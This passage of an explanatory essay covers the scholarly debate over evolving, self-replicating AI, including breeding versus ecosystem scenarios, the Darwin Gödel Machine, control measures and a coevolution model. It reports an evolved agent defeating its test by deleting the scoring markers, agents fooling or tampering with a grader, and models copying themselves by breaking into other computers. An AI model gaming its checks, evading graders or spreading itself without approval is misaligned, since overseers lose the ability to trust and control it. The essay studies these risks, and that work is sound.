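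The philosophers Maarten Boudry of Ghent and Simon Friederich of Groningen replied in 2025 with *The Selfish Machine?*. They accepted that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but pointed out that dogs do too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which made many breeds meek. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich argued that Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if nobody does.

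They called a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. By this test, AI was domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI's evolution also differs from that of an animal population because engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change, borrow ideas from rival systems and redesign a system from scratch.

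Boudry and Friederich argued that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to be lethal. They also agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that AI will be selfish just because it evolves. But breeders could remove aggressive dogs because they could see the dogs bite. Boudry and Friederich considered whether an AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, and answered that it would already have to be selfish to want to. That answer covers an AI that plans to deceive, but not organisms like Ofria's, which passed his filter without having any motives.

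### Luc Steels and evolvable AI

The dispute reached the founders of the two movements on 20 April 2026, when Luc Steels and two Hungarian biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, published a warning in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Müller studies how viruses evolve, and Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which are rare reorganisations of life such as the origin of cells with nuclei.

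Steels had built a small ecosystem himself in the 1990s, with the animal behaviour researcher David McFarland. They put behaviour-based robots, which could not reproduce, in an arena in Brussels with a charging station and several boxes containing lamps. The robots could run out of power, and the lamps drew on the same supply as the charging station, so the robots had to push against the boxes to dim the lamps and leave more power for recharging. Steels hoped that pressures like this would produce intelligent behaviour that nobody had designed.

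In 2017 he and Ramon López de Mántaras, who led an AI research institute in Barcelona, drafted the Barcelona Declaration on the development and use of AI in Europe. It called for reliable systems, explanations of their decisions, clear labels on automated messages, and rules limiting what autonomous systems may do. Its concerns were close to those of the British principles that Bryson and Winfield had helped write in 2010. It addressed the danger of people using unreliable AI too soon or for bad purposes.

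By 2026 Steels was worried about AI that reproduces. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". The release also says human control of AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete, which would rule out an open ecosystem of self-copying machines.

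Steels's view of evolution seems to have changed less than the technology has. In the 1990s he already believed that an environment could shape behaviour without a designer. That idea was promising when a person had to build every robot, but it is worrying when software can write and copy software.

### The case for a new danger

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry used the term for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. To evolve, such systems must multiply, pass on their characteristics, vary and face selection. The paper describes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection favours whatever helps a system spread and human control erodes.

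Breeding AI is already common. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists several of the paper's examples, including programs that evolve better instructions for language models. Another example, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

Their main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, where parasites evolved although Ray had set no goals. Müller and colleagues concluded that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, even in very simple systems. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* offers some support, noting that similar relationships appear in other digital ecosystems and in nature. Tierra is good evidence that cheats evolve easily, but because evolution there later stalled, it is poor evidence that dangerous abilities do.

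Müller and colleagues gave reasons to expect more from evolving AI than from Tierra. Mutations in Tierra were random, whereas a language model can suggest changes that are likely to help. AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, as Farmer and Belin predicted in 1990, and engineers can merge parts of different models. The biologists compared this merging to the way bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other species.

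They also thought the danger could arrive before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria added oxygen to the atmosphere, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms, without aiming to do so. These examples counter the objection that only a superintelligence could harm people, though both organisms could already spread without anyone choosing to copy or maintain them.

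Müller and colleagues thought domesticated animals were a misleading comparison for AI, because breeding AI might itself weaken human control. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but people select AI for its ability to think, which could help it mislead or evade them.

The researchers were more cautious about whether AI is bringing a new major transition. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks (not Rodney Brooks) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years. According to The Brighter Side of News, the PNAS paper names two thresholds that AI has not crossed, since people still maintain it and limit how freely it can evolve.

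The paper proposes ways to interrupt evolution. AI systems would need human approval before deploying or hosting themselves. Developers would keep records of merged models and of adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, and would treat both as genetic material. Regular tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage, and regulators would use licences, audits and staged releases. These measures suit a company that runs its models on its own computers, but they are much harder to apply to models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Complete central control of those models is probably no longer possible.

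### How control can breed resistance

Müller and colleagues argue that unless attempts to control evolving AI are completely effective, they will favour the systems best able to resist control, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the most resistant ones alive.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how this works. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading by themselves. In each generation every copy makes four new copies and then stops running. A clean-up tool removes 90 per cent of ordinary copies but only 50 per cent of a resistant kind, which makes up 100 of the original million. An ordinary copy then leaves an average of 0.4 survivors, and a resistant copy leaves 2:

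ordinary copies after n generations = 999,900 × 0.4ⁿ

resistant copies after n generations = 100 × 2ⁿ

| Generation | Ordinary | Resistant | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | About 160,000 | 400 | 160,400 |
| 4 | About 25,600 | 1,600 | 27,200 |
| 6 | About 4,100 | 6,400 | 10,500 |
| 8 | About 660 | 25,600 | 26,300 |
| 14 | About 3 | 1,638,400 | 1.6 million |

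The tool seems to work for six generations, as the total number of copies falls by about 99 per cent. But most of the remaining copies are resistant, and by the fourteenth generation there are more copies than at the start. Without the tool, both kinds would have multiplied fourfold each generation, and the resistant kind would have stayed at one in ten thousand copies.

However, the tool could eliminate every copy without being perfect. Each copy makes four, so removing more than three quarters of every kind would eventually be enough. This is difficult because the tool must also work on kinds that don't exist yet, and it gives an advantage to whichever of them it removes least often.

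The example also includes a resistant kind from the start. Drexler pointed out that random changes break most designed machines, so ordinary software might not produce a resistant kind for a very long time. Software that can edit its own code sensibly would be much more likely to produce one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described an AI that improves by rewriting its own code. Both sides have used this system as a test case. Jeff Clune, one of the paper's senior authors, had written about the safety of open-ended evolution in 2020. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the new system tries a change and tests the result.

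It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have it add the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

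After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model inside the agents did not change. The gains came from better editing tools and from methods such as making several attempts and picking the best.

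The archive mattered because a change that lowered the score could lead to a better agent later. In a version without it, one bad change made further progress harder. The improvements were also fairly general. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer language model, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks and the original solved 19 per cent.

Müller and colleagues thought that methods like this were moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that people had set the tests that largely decided which agents reproduced. The paper on the method supports him. The process it describes was breeding, because the agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and they ran in isolated environments with time limits.

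Unlike cattle, though, the agents were learning to be better at changing agents. Choosing the tests didn't guarantee the outcome people wanted either. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the project, described a side experiment in which the system was used to reduce its agents' false claims that they had used a tool. One agent got full marks by removing the markers that the scoring code relied on to detect such claims. The researchers found out because they had a record of every change. The case shows that people can control reproduction completely and still breed an agent that defeats the test.

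Some other systems can change more of themselves. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how promising an agent's descendants are as a group. By Boudry's test, an agent that rewrites its own methods is still domesticated as long as people decide which agents continue. That decision may be harder to make well if the agents keep changing while they work.

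### Boudry's letter and the reply

Boudry takes evolution more seriously than most critics of AI risk do. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls evolution a proven way to produce selfish creatures, and says instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked. In his letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral" (July 2026), he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is.

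Boudry had already answered their main objections to the comparison with domestic animals. They argued that nobody is in overall charge of breeding once thousands of people can copy and modify a model. He replied that nobody was in charge of breeding medieval crops either, and that people with different tastes would pull AI in different directions. Different tastes make it less likely that all AI becomes dangerous in the same way, but more likely that somebody breeds a dangerous kind, and one such kind may be enough to cause harm if it spreads well.

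Boudry accepted that criminals might breed AI for attacks or for evading filters, but he attributed the resulting harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. This distinction matters more for assigning blame than for stopping such a program, which would be just as hard to remove whether its breeder selected for the ability to hide or that ability evolved blindly.

He also cited chess programs as evidence that greater ability doesn't make an AI want to escape. They have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control, but they only play chess.

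Boudry thought it plausible that AI would go feral at some point. If it did, he expected a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and which has never caused truly catastrophic damage. However, he and Friederich had observed in their own paper that most computer viruses don't mutate. The history of viruses that change only when somebody rewrites them is only weak evidence about programs that adapt by themselves.

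Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) began *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle, quoting the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They went further and said that people must prepare for the worst outcome that any expert considers possible. Their version drops the declaration's limit to "cost-effective" measures, and almost any restriction would pass if the worst outcome were the only consideration. Their central proposal, to require approval before AI copies itself, hardly needs such a strong principle, because it would cost little and Boudry supports their measures against self-replicating AI.

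Their best point was that a breeder of complex AI has to judge it mostly by its behaviour, and a limited number of tests will probably miss a failure that is both rare and catastrophic. This applies even if AI never goes feral.

They also cited experiments in which current AI models copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They acknowledged that this ability had not come from evolution, but thought it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. For that to happen, the copies must also vary, pass on their differences and find computers to run on for many generations. Still, Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on people controlling reproduction, which is harder to take for granted once the software is able to reproduce without them.

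Another part of the reply is much weaker. Müller and colleagues wrote that people should be alarmed because they and Hendrycks had arrived at the same "intuition", although they stated in the reply's title that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition.

### From a warning to a checklist

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who work at medical research institutions in India, accepted the warning but saw no way for a regulator to apply it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), they proposed assessing whether an AI system and the software around it contain a working evolutionary loop, and listed five properties to check. The table applies their list to Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

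| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | Yes | Yes, when the surrounding program selects a parent |
| Passes on changes | Yes, in its instructions | Yes, in its code |
| Has a source of variation | Random errors | Edits by a language model |
| Faces selection | Competition for memory and processor time | Scores on programming tests |
| Can act on the outside world | No | Very little, because it runs in isolation |

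The two systems look almost alike on this list, although one is the standard example of an ecosystem and the other is a case of breeding. An assessor would also have to record who controls the selection. The list shows clearly that access to the outside world would make either system more dangerous.

Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to keep a family tree of every prompt, memory, tool and merged model. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. These rules are sensible, but most are yes-or-no conditions, and Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or persistence is too much.

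One suitable measure would be the average number of surviving copies each copy leaves. Epidemiologists track the equivalent number for infections. A population grows when this number is above 1. In the worked example, it was 0.4 for ordinary copies and 2 for resistant ones. A regulator would have to measure it separately for each kind of copy, because the average for the whole population in the example stayed below 1 until the sixth generation.

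### When helping people pays

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of MIT's business school, asked in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) whether natural selection could favour AI that helps people. They started from Butler's suggestion that machines would need people and so treat them kindly, and they cited Farmer and Belin as forerunners. Lo is affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute.

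In Lo and Zhao's model, each AI copy either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to make more copies. They call these choices aligned and self-directed. Now and then a failure hits every copy in a family at once, for example because they share a flaw. People then restore some of the copies and try to choose the ones that helped them. Helping people therefore slows a family's growth in normal times but improves its chances after a shared failure.

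If people offer no other reward, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour:

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)R/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, c is the fraction of resources used in helping, and s is how often people correctly tell helpful copies from selfish ones. R is the AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. A result below zero means that no behaviour is aligned, and a result above 1 means that all of it is. The table uses a p of 2 per cent and a c of 5 per cent.

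| How often people judge correctly | Self-repair compared with human repair | Aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 40% |
| 90% | None | 28% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
| 75% | None | None |
| 100% | 50% | None |

Some aligned behaviour may not be enough for people to survive alongside AI that can outgrow them without their help. In the model, if an aligned act does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and AI's influence grows without limit, the human population shrinks to nothing unless at least half of AI behaviour is aligned.

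In the model, AI that cannot repair itself is much safer. If people's ability to restore it shrinks with their numbers, each failure harms AI more as the human population declines. The AI population then falls too, and people recover. Boudry had argued that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but the model suggests that this is reassuring only while AI depends on people.

Chance can decide the outcome in between. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, aligned behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of the runs that Lo and Zhao show, five early failures held AI back long enough for people to flourish. In another, with only one early failure, AI grew faster and people died out.

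Lo and Zhao also considered penalties for copies that people judge to be selfish. A weak penalty doesn't deter them, and a very strong one can make faking good behaviour or evading the judges more worthwhile than behaving well. They cite a real case of evasion, a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The agents were not competing to reproduce, so the case doesn't show that selection among copies produces evasion.

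The model's bleakest results follow from its assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI reduces human population growth, but they don't estimate by how much. They also assume that AI families grow by reinvesting what they earn. Companies now decide which models to train and run, so the results apply to a world in which that has changed.

Self-repair is the most useful quantity in the model to monitor. Müller and colleagues named self-maintenance as a threshold that AI has not yet crossed. Engineers have commercial reasons to build systems that cross it, since a system that recovers from failures without human help is cheaper to run.
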